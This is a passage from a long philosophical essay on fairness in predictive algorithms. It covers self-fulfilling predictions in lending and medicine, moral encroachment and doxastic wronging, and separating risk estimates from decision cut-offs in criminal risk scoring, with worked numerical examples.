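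In lending, for example, a bank's estimate of a borrower's risk affects the interest rate, which in turn affects the borrower's finances (*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, 2022). Suppose a bank charges a low rate to anyone whose risk of default it puts below 15% and a high rate to everyone else. Two towns have identical residents, of whom 10% would default at the low rate and 20% at the high rate. If the bank predicts 10% for one town and 20% for the other, both predictions come true. The score is calibrated in both towns and retraining would not change it, even though the bank's interest rates caused the entire difference in defaults.

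The more accurate prediction can be worse for the borrowers. If 95% of people defaulted at the high interest rate, the bank could predict individual outcomes more accurately by charging everyone that rate, because nearly all of them would default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect outcomes, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

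In medicine, using an accurate model can lead to avoidable deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, although they respond best to radiotherapy.

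To put invented numbers on this, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| Tumour growth | Survive six months with radiotherapy | Survive six months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80 | 80 |
| Fast | 40 | 20 |

The model is trained on past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, and correctly predicts 80% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. As a result, 20 more patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, while the patients who still get radiotherapy gain nothing from it.

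A common check would make the model look better after this change. Medical researchers often measure how likely a model is to give a higher score to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This probability rises from 0.71 to 0.80 because survival now differs more between patients with fast-growing tumours and the others. Checking calibration would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will correctly predict 20%, and withholding treatment will look even more sensible.

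Requiring a model to stay calibrated after a hospital adopts it is not a good safeguard either. In this example, the original prediction of 40% could have stayed correct only if radiotherapy made no difference to fast-growing tumours. More generally, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a hospital previously treated everyone or no one, a model that is calibrated both before and after it guides treatment has either changed nobody's treatment or changed only treatments that have no effect. Conversely, a useful model may look worse over time. If doctors give drugs to everyone with a 30% predicted risk of a heart attack, and only 20% have one because the drugs work, the prediction will turn out too high.

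These results are the clearest support for Narayanan's complaint about the statistical properties of algorithms. The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, but intensive care has the same structure. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rules out ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If this rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may worsen, and doctors will not notice if improvements in ECMO would now save them.

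Doctors who withdraw life support from a coma patient because of a poor prognosis make that prognosis come true, as Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*. Nobody can then check whether the patient would have died anyway. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. That would help, but doctors probably choose such patients because they seem more likely to recover, so their survival rate may overstate the chances of other patients with a poor prognosis.

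The best evidence would come from a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this over comparing results before and after a hospital adopts the model, since other things may change at the same time. The hospital should choose whom to treat by estimating how much each patient would gain from treatment, rather than how long they are likely to live.

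Better estimates of benefit would have saved the 20 patients in the example without any appeal to fairness. But suppose one group of patients gains less from radiotherapy because years of poor care have led to late diagnoses. A hospital with too few places would save the most lives by treating other people first, and its estimates would be true. Anyone who still objected would have to argue that the hospital ought to accept more deaths overall to give the neglected group a fairer chance.

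## Whether moral reasons can bear on belief

Some philosophers think moral reasons can affect what someone should believe, whereas most people assume that evidence alone settles this and that morality applies only to actions. On one view, whether a belief about another person is justified depends partly on how bad it would be if the belief were false. On another, a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. If either view is right, someone could refuse to believe a well-supported claim for moral reasons without making a mistake.

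The debate grew out of an incident in Washington in 1995. The night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club, where he had been the first black member. A white woman handed him her coat ticket and ordered him to fetch her coat. He told her that one of the attendants, all of whom wore uniforms, could perhaps help.

The woman was wrong, but Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, points out that she had not ignored the base rate. Very few of the club's members were black, and nearly all of its attendants were. Gendler illustrates the classic error of ignoring base rates with an exercise for CIA analysts. A pilot who identifies fighter jets correctly 80% of the time reports a Cambodian jet in an area where 85% of the jets are Vietnamese and the other 15% are Cambodian. Out of 100 jets, the pilot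 would call 29 Cambodian and be right about 12 of them, so the chance that this jet is Cambodian is only 41%.

Gendler sees a dilemma for people who live in a racially divided society but reject the division. If they fail to absorb facts like the one about the club's staff, they neglect base rates. If they do absorb them, they form automatic associations that they disown and must work to suppress. Gendler concludes that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

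The evidence for the second half of the dilemma is psychological. In experiments by Jennifer Richeson and colleagues, white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a white one. Large replications of related work on mental depletion have since found little or no effect, so this evidence deserves caution. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* replies to Gendler that people do not activate everything they have stored in memory, and can arrange their surroundings to keep the biasing associations inactive.

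Gendler also expects a perfectly rational person to treat people of different races differently as long as crime rates differ between those races. But the woman could have known that most black men at the club were attendants and still made it a rule to ask only people in uniform. Gendler allows for a similar choice about insurance premiums.

### Raising the bar for belief

Many philosophers have tried to escape the dilemma by changing the standard for justified belief. Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is epistemically justified, meaning justified in the way that knowledge requires. In most versions, a belief needs more evidence when being wrong would be morally worse. A 90% chance might be enough to justify believing that a stranger's car is grey, but not that a black man in the lobby is there to fetch coats.

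The idea extends an older one about practical stakes, which Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) illustrate in *Morality Does Not Encroach* with a person who remembers a bank's opening hours from its website. Normally we would say that this person knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If their livelihood depended on the bank being open, they ought to check, and some philosophers infer that they would no longer know. Others reply that they would still know but should not act on that knowledge without checking.

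Fritz and Jackson (2020), in *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment*, call the version closest to this "moderate" encroachment. In their example, a shipbuilder sends passengers to sea in a ship that is only 85% likely to be seaworthy. According to moderate encroachment, the wrongness of sending the ship helps explain why the shipbuilder isn't justified in believing it safe. "Radical" encroachment appeals to the moral status of the belief itself, regardless of what anyone does with it.

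Defenders also disagree about how the stakes matter. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, argues that the standard of evidence shifts with the stakes. Sarah Moss thinks that a justified belief must rule out the relevant alternatives, and that moral considerations can make the possibility that this person is an exception relevant. Renée Bolinger emphasises how harms accumulate when many people make the same mistake. If 95% of the black men at a club are attendants and every guest assumes that they all are, each guest is right 95% of the time, but every guest mistakes every black member for an attendant.

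None of this is the moralistic fallacy, because a guest who demands more evidence suspends judgment about whether Franklin is an attendant and does not conclude that he is a member. Mark Schroeder, another defender, holds that moral considerations can count against a belief but never in its favour. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* goes beyond that limit and considers racial generalisations for which high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify.

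### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Radical encroachment usually rests on doxastic wronging, the claim that one person can wrong another just by what they believe about them. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2020) distinguishes the two. Encroachment is about when beliefs are justified, while doxastic wronging is about the part beliefs play in relationships.

Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, describe a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. At a reception, a visiting speaker spills wine on the alcoholic's sleeve. The alcoholic goes home proud of not having drunk anything, but their spouse smells the wine and concludes that they have relapsed. The alcoholic is hurt and may feel owed an apology. An apology for failing to ask first, or for letting the suspicion show, would seem incomplete if the spouse still believed the alcoholic had relapsed. Basu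 and Schroeder infer that the belief itself is part of the wrong.

One objection is that people can't choose their beliefs, so a belief can't wrong anyone, just as a tornado that destroys a single house on a street doesn't wrong its owner. Basu and Schroeder reply that evidence leaves people some freedom over what they believe. Someone who hears a great deal about the name of a pop star's dog, and doesn't care, need not form any belief about it. People also demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike, as tobacco companies did about lung cancer. That example shows that motives influence belief, but the tobacco companies were reasoning badly.

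Basu and Schroeder turn to encroachment because of a second difficulty. It would be odd for the spouse to apologise for a belief while insisting that it met every standard of good reasoning, so they conclude that a belief that meets all those standards can't wrong anyone. But the smell of wine and a history of relapses would normally be enough evidence to believe there had been another relapse. To explain why the spouse's belief is unjustified, they say that the moral stakes increase the evidence it needs.

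A sceptic can accept that the apology would be odd and draw the opposite conclusion, that a belief with good enough evidence wrongs nobody. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the idea that beliefs can wrong people at all. In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) accept the idea but admit that it is puzzling, because moral considerations have no bearing on whether a belief is true, and the considerations that do seem to leave nothing for morality to add.

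The test of the incomplete apology is also less clear than it seems, because people have usually learned the truth by the time they apologise. A spouse who has heard about the spilled wine and still believes the alcoholic relapsed is either ignoring evidence or assuming the alcoholic is lying. Either would explain why the apology seems inadequate.

Goodsell and Hawthorne test the idea by keeping the belief and changing what the believer does. Sally, a union organiser, visits a club where nearly everyone of her ethnicity is staff. She meets Jim, who shares her ethnicity. She assumes he works there and introduces herself, hoping to help the staff unionise, but Jim is a member and an eminent scholar. Sally has the same kind of evidence as the woman at the Cosmos Club and makes the same mistake, but it is far from clear that she has wronged Jim. If she hasn't, the woman at the Cosmos Club wronged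 Franklin mainly by ordering him to fetch a coat, or by the contempt behind the order.

### The evidence the woman ignored

Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, defends evidentialism, the traditional view that justification depends only on evidence. Gardiner argues that the people in these examples already make ordinary mistakes in handling evidence. The woman at the club overlooked Franklin's clothes and the fact that he was 80.

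The man's clothes should have mattered a lot, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 95% of the black men in the club were attendants, which makes the odds 19 to 1. If an attendant had a 1% chance of being out of uniform and members never wore one, seeing a man in a suit divides the odds by 100. That leaves 0.19 to 1, or a 16% chance that he was an attendant. The woman looked only at the base rate, the opposite of the mistake made by the analysts in the CIA exercise, who look only at the individual case. Gardiner thinks errors like hers are common because people give race and sex too much weight, as when a visitor to an office assumes that a woman in a lab coat is an administrative assistant. Another ordinary error, which follows from Munton's point, is accepting the misleading implications of a true generalisation.

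Gardiner adds that statistics rarely justify outright belief about an individual, even when no moral reasons are involved. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we may believe that it was probably yellow, but not simply that it was yellow.

This reply works well for Franklin's case, but less well for a case without any ordinary error, which Goodsell and Hawthorne try to construct. In their example, a racist owner allowed only white people to join his club until yesterday. Today he had an unpredictable change of heart and admitted Jacob, who isn't white. Jerry, who saw the old policy in force yesterday, takes Jacob for staff and demands his coat. On any earlier day, Jerry would have known that a man at the club who wasn't white was staff. He has no reason to suspect a change, and he correctly deduces his conclusion from what he justifiably believes.

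Defenders of encroachment could say Jerry's belief is unjustified, but they would have to explain which step of his reasoning failed. Goodsell and Hawthorne think it more plausible that he was justified but unlucky, and that he wronged Jacob by making the demand. An evidentialist who wants to avoid a conflict between morality and evidence has to say the same. Jerry can still be criticized for his manners, since he shouldn't order staff about either.

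Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, argues that morality itself requires people to believe only what their evidence suggests, because they should not believe what they must not assert, and they must not assert what the evidence does not suggest. This forbids unsupported beliefs but does not require anyone to form every belief the evidence would support. A guest at the Cosmos Club who formed no opinion about Franklin's job would satisfy Weber, Basu and Schroeder. Gendler's dilemma is therefore easier to escape for outright beliefs, which people can often do without, than for probability estimates.

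### Facts that help the disadvantaged

If moral stakes make unwelcome beliefs harder to justify, people may fail to recognise injustice. Black people are overrepresented in American prisons, and Gardiner argues that this matters because of its effect on individuals. A particular black child is more likely to go to prison than a particular white child, and someone who refuses to apply the statistic to individuals misses part of the injustice. Similarly, knowing how rarely first-generation college students become professors helps people appreciate the achievement of one who does.

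Selective caution also produces odd sets of beliefs. Gardiner imagines a teacher who believes that half the class will do better than average but declines to believe anything about the other half. The teacher may be kind but has not followed the evidence.

A defender of moral encroachment can answer part of this. The claim that a black child runs a higher risk of prison is about probability, so a higher standard of evidence for outright belief does not rule it out. That standard also depends on which mistakes are counted. Failing to believe that a family is poor may deprive it of help, and a defender who weighs moral harms should count that one too. But the defender then needs a moral argument about which error is worse, and people who disagree about that will disagree about which beliefs are justified. They could avoid this by agreeing on the probability first and arguing about the harms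 separately.

### "He is an attendant" and "70% likely"

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with a credence of 70% that a man is an attendant leaves open the possibility that he isn't. According to Fritz and Jackson, almost all defenders of radical encroachment apply it to outright belief but not to credence. On that view, a guest may not be justified in believing that Franklin is an attendant, but the stakes don't change the probability that he is one.

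Fritz and Jackson argue that the exemption is hard to defend. The spouse who thinks the alcoholic has *probably* relapsed also causes hurt and might seem to owe an apology. Goodsell and Hawthorne add that racist and sexist attitudes are often suspicions rather than settled beliefs. A woman who grips her handbag when a stranger of a certain ethnicity approaches doesn't believe he will rob her, because if she did, she would do more than tighten her grip.

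*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends the exemption by arguing that forming a belief closes an inquiry, while updating a credence does not, and that belief has a special connection with blame. This explains why the spouse's "you've been drinking" is worse than "I'm worried that you have". But it doesn't help a man who is refused a job because an employer who hasn't closed the inquiry puts his chance of stealing at 20%.

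Others think moral reasons can also bear on probabilities. Moss applies moral encroachment to opinions of every kind, including credences. Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that even a small moral adjustment conflicts with the requirement that probabilities be consistent with one another. Suppose a visitor knows that exactly 10 of a firm's 100 women are managers but can't tell which. The visitor's credences that each woman is a manager must add up to 10. If the visitor raises each one from 10% to 20% out of respect, they add up to 20, which contradicts what the visitor knows.

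### Moral costs and starting assumptions

Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, look for a way moral stakes can affect credences without making them inconsistent. They imagine someone who reads in a newspaper about a survey of 500 women working at universities, of whom 150 were faculty and 350 were administrative assistants. This person later meets Mary, who is about to start work at the local university, and has to estimate how likely she is to be a faculty member.

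The answer depends on what the reader assumed before seeing the survey. We can represent these assumptions as imaginary earlier encounters, with *a* women who were faculty and *b* who were assistants. After the survey, the reader's credence that Mary is faculty should be

(*a* + 150) / (*a* + *b* + 500)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the result is 30%. But a reader may think it worse to underestimate a woman's chance of being faculty than to overestimate it, and Babic and Johnson King argue that such a reader may start from a higher estimate. With 300 imaginary faculty members and 100 imaginary assistants, the result is 450/900, or 50%. This reader has followed the rules of probability throughout and still does not think that Mary is probably an assistant. (Babic and Johnson King say that these starting assumptions average 70%, but 300 out of 400 is 75%. Using 350 and 150 would give both the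 70% they want and the same final answer.)

They allow that a reader who treats the two errors as equally bad is rational too, and write that the problem with this person is "simply that they are a jerk".

A dislike of one kind of error can at most justify the starting average, but the final answer depends mostly on the strength of the starting assumptions. With 3 imaginary faculty members and 1 assistant, the starting average is still 75%, but the final answer is 153/504, or 30%. To reach 50%, the reader must give 400 imaginary women almost as much weight as the 500 in the survey, and the moral harm of an error doesn't explain why they should.

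Babic and Johnson King do not think that every starting assumption is reasonable, and they accept that enough evidence will overwhelm any reasonable one. If the survey had covered 5,000 women with the same proportions, their cautious reader would put Mary's chance at 33%. They also agree that the reader's credence would have to be 30% if Mary were one of the women in the survey and the reader knew nothing else to distinguish her from the others.

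They also see moral reasons against too much reluctance. Being slow to assume that a woman is an assistant can suggest that the job is shameful. People who want to reduce the imprisonment of African Americans need to accept accurate figures about it.

### A model that reports only probabilities

The court's tool in the running example estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending at 60%. This estimate is not an outright belief that he will reoffend, so a higher standard for outright belief gives the tool's makers no reason to change the score. The standard does apply to a judge who reads "60%" and concludes that the defendant will reoffend. Gardiner too would object to that conclusion, because four in ten people with this score do not reoffend.

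Moss's broader view might imply that the score itself should change. Suppose the developers lower it from 60% to 50% for high scorers in group A, because mistakes about them add to a history of injustice. In the court's table, 360 of these 600 people, or 60%, would still reoffend, so the score would no longer be calibrated. A judge who didn't know about the adjustment and also gave extra weight to the harm of wrongful detention would count the same harm twice.

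On Babic and Johnson King's argument, the makers have more freedom where data are scarce. For a group with only ten past cases, the score depends heavily on starting assumptions that the makers have to choose. With thousands of cases, any reasonable choice gives almost the same score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two philosophers hold in later work from 2025 that fairness requires caring equally about each group. Like Hellman, they treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as evidence of unfairness. This test applies to the court's cut-off, not to the probability itself.

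Gardiner reports Basu's view that it is a moral mistake to treat people as objects to study and predict, as Sherlock Holmes does, even when the prediction is as harmless as what someone ate for breakfast. A defendant could make this complaint about a score of 10% or 60%, however accurate it was, so changing the estimate would not answer it. Someone who accepts this argument should ask the court to stop scoring people.

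## Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

A court that scores defendants for risk can keep its moral aims out of the scores and put them into the decision rule. It can estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then decide openly what to do with people at each level of risk. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that researchers have usually judged risk scores by the decisions people base on them, and argues for judging the scores separately.

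### Unfair predictions and unfair allocations

Beigang distinguishes two kinds of fairness. Predictive fairness requires that predictions contain no systematic errors against a group. Allocative fairness requires that decisions distribute a benefit or burden according to whatever principle ought to govern it. To test for allocative fairness, Beigang imagines that every prediction is perfectly accurate and asks who would get the benefit or burden. Any unfairness that remains comes from the way decisions are made, not from the predictions.

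In one of Beigang's examples, a tool predicts whether eight former offenders will commit another crime. Four are white and four are not, and half of each group will reoffend. The tool assigns each person a risk of 20% or 80%, based only on where they live, and recommends extra monitoring for anyone above 70%. Among those who will not reoffend, the average prediction is 20% for white people and 50% for the others. With perfect predictions, the same rule would monitor only people who will reoffend, so Beigang blames the predictions, and the remedy is better information about each person.

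In a second example, eight people apply to university, and four of them have dyslexia. The predictions are equally good for both groups, but two of the four applicants without dyslexia get in and only one of the four with it. Perfect predictions would not change this, since only one of the dyslexic applicants would go on to get good grades. Someone who thinks dyslexia ought not to affect the chance of admission should therefore ask for a different decision rule, such as a lower cut-off for dyslexic applicants.

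The distinction between estimate and decision also answers some objections to fairness measures. Suppose a university's student loans meet a requirement of equal error rates across groups, and then one student who could have repaid turns the loan down. If the requirement applied to the loans, the university might absurdly have to withdraw offers from students in other groups to restore equality. Applying the requirement to the predictions avoids this problem, because the student's refusal doesn't change any of them.

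Beigang tests the monitoring tool by comparing average predictions among people with the same outcome. By that standard the court's calibrated score is biased too, because people who do not reoffend score higher on average in A than in B. Separating the estimate from the decision does not settle which standard the estimate should meet, and Beigang leaves that choice open.

### Deriving the cut-off

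Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will reoffend if released. Let *c*1 be the cost of a false positive (detaining someone who would not have reoffended) and *c*2 the cost of a false negative (releasing someone who does). Detaining the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*1, and releasing them has an expected cost of *pc*2. A court that wants to minimise expected cost should detain if

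(1 − *p*)*c*1 < *pc*2

Adding *pc*1 to both sides gives *c*1 < *p*(*c*1 + *c*2), so the court should detain if

*p* > *c*1/(*c*1 + *c*2)

If a needless detention is as bad as a mistaken release, the cut-off is 50%. If it is one and a half times as bad, the cut-off is 60%.

This formula assigns no loss to detaining someone who would have reoffended. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) counts a loss *d* for every detention. If preventing a crime has benefit *b*, the court should detain when the expected benefit *pb* exceeds *d*, so the cut-off for *p* is *d*/*b*. The two formulas agree if *c*1 is *d* and *c*2 is *b* − *d*, because releasing a reoffender allows a crime but avoids the loss from a detention. If *b* is twice *d*, the cut-off is again 50%.

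The values assigned to the harms are moral judgments, though evidence can inform them. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even a short time in jail does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. In the formula, this means *d* is so large relative to *b* that the cut-off is higher than any risk the tools can reliably detect. The survey shows how people would weigh the two harms if both fell on themselves, but a court also has to decide whether it may jail a defendant to spare someone else from a crime.

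A single cut-off follows only if the harms of a decision are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, that a lender may not have enough money for every qualified borrower, and that a decision about one person can affect others. Using the same cut-off for both groups is therefore a moral position, as is using different ones.

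### Changing the cut-off and keeping the predictor

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a planner who wants more equal results should use the same predictive model as one who does not, and change only how the predictions are used, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. They consider it a mistake to build the aim of equality into the model itself.

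Suppose a university cares about how well its students do and also about how many come from a disadvantaged group. However many places it gives that group, it does best to choose the applicants in the group who are most likely to succeed, and for this it needs the most accurate ranking available. Its concern for equity affects how many places the group gets, but gives it no reason to want a less accurate ranking.

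The most accurate predictor may use group membership. In a study of college admissions, including race increased both equity and efficiency. COMPAS gives men and women with the same record the same risk score, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with that score did so more than 60% of the time. A judge who applied one cut-off to these scores would detain some women and release riskier men. Phenomenal World's *Visible Constraint* quotes Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues as recommending the use of race and gender "absent legal constraints". That qualification matters because the law often forbids group-specific rules.

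In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues extend the argument to biased data. They argue that a planner should still use biased data that contain some information about the outcome. If private firms may want to discriminate, they argue that a regulator should make the firms disclose their algorithms but should not otherwise restrict how the firms train them.

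The result for the planner assumes that whoever cares about equity also controls the decision rule. A developer who sells scores to courts that use a fixed cut-off doesn't control the rule, so changing the scores may be the developer's only way to change who goes to jail. Hedden allowed that designers might alter a fair predictor in this kind of case. But the developer would be overriding the court's decision without telling the court.

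### The price of equal false positive rates

Suppose the court has been detaining everyone with a high score and now wants to lower A's false positive rate from 40% to B's 10%. It leaves every score unchanged and draws lots to detain only 150 of A's 600 high scorers. Of those 150, 90 would have reoffended and 60 would not, so A's false positive rate is now 60 out of the 600 people in A who do not reoffend, or 10%.

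| Decision rule | Wrongly detained, both groups | Reoffenders released, both groups | False positive rate in A | False negative rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain all high scorers | 320 | 120 | 40% | 10% |
| Detain B's high scorers and 150 of A's | 140 | 390 | 10% | 77.5% |
| Release everyone | 0 | 600 | 0% | 100% |

The lottery spares 180 people a needless detention and releases 270 more reoffenders. If the court thinks the two errors are equally bad, it is accepting the equivalent of 90 more mistaken releases to equalize false positive rates. People can disagree about whether equality justifies that loss. If the court thinks a needless detention is more than one and a half times as bad as a mistaken release, the lottery reduces total harm, but releasing everyone would reduce it further.

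People can also argue about who is harmed. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so many of the additional victims would probably belong to A's own community. But jailing people also harms their communities, and the 180 people who avoid jail because of the lottery belong to A too.

The court has to draw lots only because the example has just two scores. With finer scores, it could detain the riskiest people in A. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that the least costly way to equalise false positive rates is to set a cut-off for each group and detain everyone above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this to violent crime in Broward County, assuming that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes the best cut-off 25%. Equal false positive rates would require cut-offs of 31%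 for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these two figures the wrong way round, which contradicts its own remark that white defendants would face too strict a cut-off.)

On these figures, a white defendant with a 20% risk would go to jail and a black defendant with a 28% risk would go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that equalising the rates can harm both groups. They are right if 25% is the best cut-off for each group and equal rates have no value in themselves. Defenders of equal rates deny at least one of those premises.

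### What changes if the scores are lowered

The tool's makers could bring about the same 150 detentions in A by changing the scores. Suppose they pick 450 of A's high scorers at random and relabel them "low". The court still detains everyone with a high score, so its decisions have the same results as the lottery, including the same number of crimes. But 850 people in A now have a score of 10%, and 310 of them, or 36%, will reoffend. A judge who reads "10%" has no way of knowing this, nor does an official who uses the same scores to decide who needs support after release. Nobody outside the company can find out until the crimes have happened.

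The makers could also hide the trade-off without making the scores false. If they gave all 850 people the true average of 36%, the scores would pass a calibration check, and a court with a cut-off of 50% would again detain only the other 150. But the makers would have discarded most of what they knew. The averaging would lower the chance that a random reoffender in A outranks a random person in A who did not reoffend from 75% to 56%, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

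Corbett-Davies and Goel did much the same with the Broward data, merging low-risk and high-risk black defendants and giving them their average score. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the same measure of ranking had fallen from 76% to 57%. The black defendants whom the court would still detain were "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest. The 150 people in the court's lottery are unlucky too, but the court knows that it is drawing lots and can choose better once it has finer scores.

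A bank can discard information to discriminate. If it bases its estimates only on applicants' neighbourhoods, its scores may be calibrated within each racial group even though it turns away creditworthy black applicants who live in poor areas. Separating the estimate from the decision therefore requires the best estimate available, and a calibrated estimate may be much less accurate than that.

In a later paper under the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that formal definitions of fairness typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would serve all of the decision-maker's aims better, including diversity. Someone who wants a more diverse class should therefore pursue diversity directly when choosing whom to admit, rather than rely on a statistical constraint to produce it.

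### Whether accuracy and fairness compete

Researchers often describe such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that this framing is itself a normative choice. Talking about the "cost of fairness" means fairness has to be defended, though one could equally talk about the cost of accuracy. They add that accuracy usually means agreement with recorded labels, which may be wrong. If a bank's records mark creditworthy black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that corrects the mistake will look less accurate when tested against those records.

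In *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue that a framing cannot create differences between groups, and that where groups do differ, accurate results will differ too. They also accuse researchers of the is-ought fallacy for calling a true value "biased" when it leads to unequal results. Rejecting a true value on moral grounds is actually the reverse error, the moralistic fallacy, but the criticism is fair against anyone who does this.

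Poe and El Mestari are right that predictions cannot be both accurate and equal when outcomes differ. But this forces a trade-off only if the predictions themselves must be equal. The court's lottery changes no estimate, so it does not reduce accuracy. It does lead to the release of 270 more reoffenders, and calling this a loss of accuracy obscures what people are being asked to accept.

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, proposes putting both aims on a single scale:

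overall value = constant + *w*1*u*1 + *w*2*u*2 + …

Each *u* is the value of an algorithm's result on one measure of accuracy or fairness, and each *w* is the weight given to that measure. The argument adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Kinney imagines an advocate for each measure who cares only about that measure. He assumes that if every advocate is indifferent between two gambles over the results, the overall evaluation should rate them equally. The theorem then implies that the overall value is a weighted sum.

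Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have criticised premises of this kind, because two gambles can look equally good to everyone beforehand even if only one could turn out terribly for somebody. Kinney answers that no real person suffers when an advocate does badly, since the advocates are imaginary, but the defendants whose error rates the measures describe are real. Kinney leaves the choice of weights to moral and political debate, and the premise about indifference does not require them to be positive.

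Kinney's illustration with COMPAS depends heavily on the choice of each *u*. If the value of a result is one divided by its shortfall from perfection, COMPAS gets 6.90 for racial equality among people who did not reoffend, and 2.18 and 1.35 on two measures of accuracy. COMPAS, which ProPublica called biased, then looks best to someone who cares only about racial equality. Taking the logarithm of the 6.90 reduces it to 1.93, and COMPAS now looks best to someone who cares only about the first accuracy measure. Kinney also treats a COMPAS score of 7 as a 70% risk, although the scores are ranks, not probabilities. This probably makes COMPAS look less accurate than it is.

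Maximising a weighted sum can also mean discarding information for no benefit. In the court's example, averaging the scores of 850 people in A closes a gap of 30 percentage points in false positive rates but raises the average squared error across both groups from 0.150 to 0.176. If value falls in proportion to the gap and the error, anyone who gives accuracy less than about 92% of the weight will prefer the averaged scores. Yet the lottery closes the same gap and keeps the better scores. Kinney's method is more useful to a buyer who must choose between finished tools and cannot change how anyone uses them.

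### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Keeping the estimate apart from the decision assumes that people can make estimates without making moral judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), arguing that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

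Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a scientist who doesn't know which cannot set a standard of proof that suits both. The court's tool works as Jeffrey advised, since its output is a risk of 60% and the court makes the decision.

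Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that someone who is 60% confident of rain need not also accept a claim about their own confidence. This answer works better for private opinions than for published scores, because the makers of a risk tool have to choose their data and methods and, at some point, stop checking for errors.

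Heather Douglas developed this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make choices that could be wrong long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists examined slides of rats' livers for a study published in 1978, and experts who later reviewed the slides disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Classifying a borderline growth as cancerous raises the estimated risk and may lead to needless regulation, while classifying it as harmless lowers the estimate and may leave people exposed to a poison.

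Risk tools involve similar choices. Suppose 600 people in A have high scores, and the court counts 360 of them as reoffenders, including 60 who were arrested but whose charges prosecutors dropped. The high scorers' risk is 60% if those 60 are counted and 50% if they aren't. If the court's cut-off is 55%, whoever decides how to count those arrests also decides whether all 600 people go to jail. In a case like this, the tool's makers should publish both figures. But six such choices would produce 64 combinations, and no judge could make sense of 64 scores for one defendant.

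Beigang considers the related objection that forming a belief is a kind of decision, and replies that believing something does not allocate any goods. That is true, but it does not answer Douglas, because the makers' choices about data affect who gets what once the court applies its cut-off.

In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence. On her view, a developer could consider which mistake would be worse when deciding how to count a doubtful arrest, but could not lower a score just because a high one would be unwelcome.

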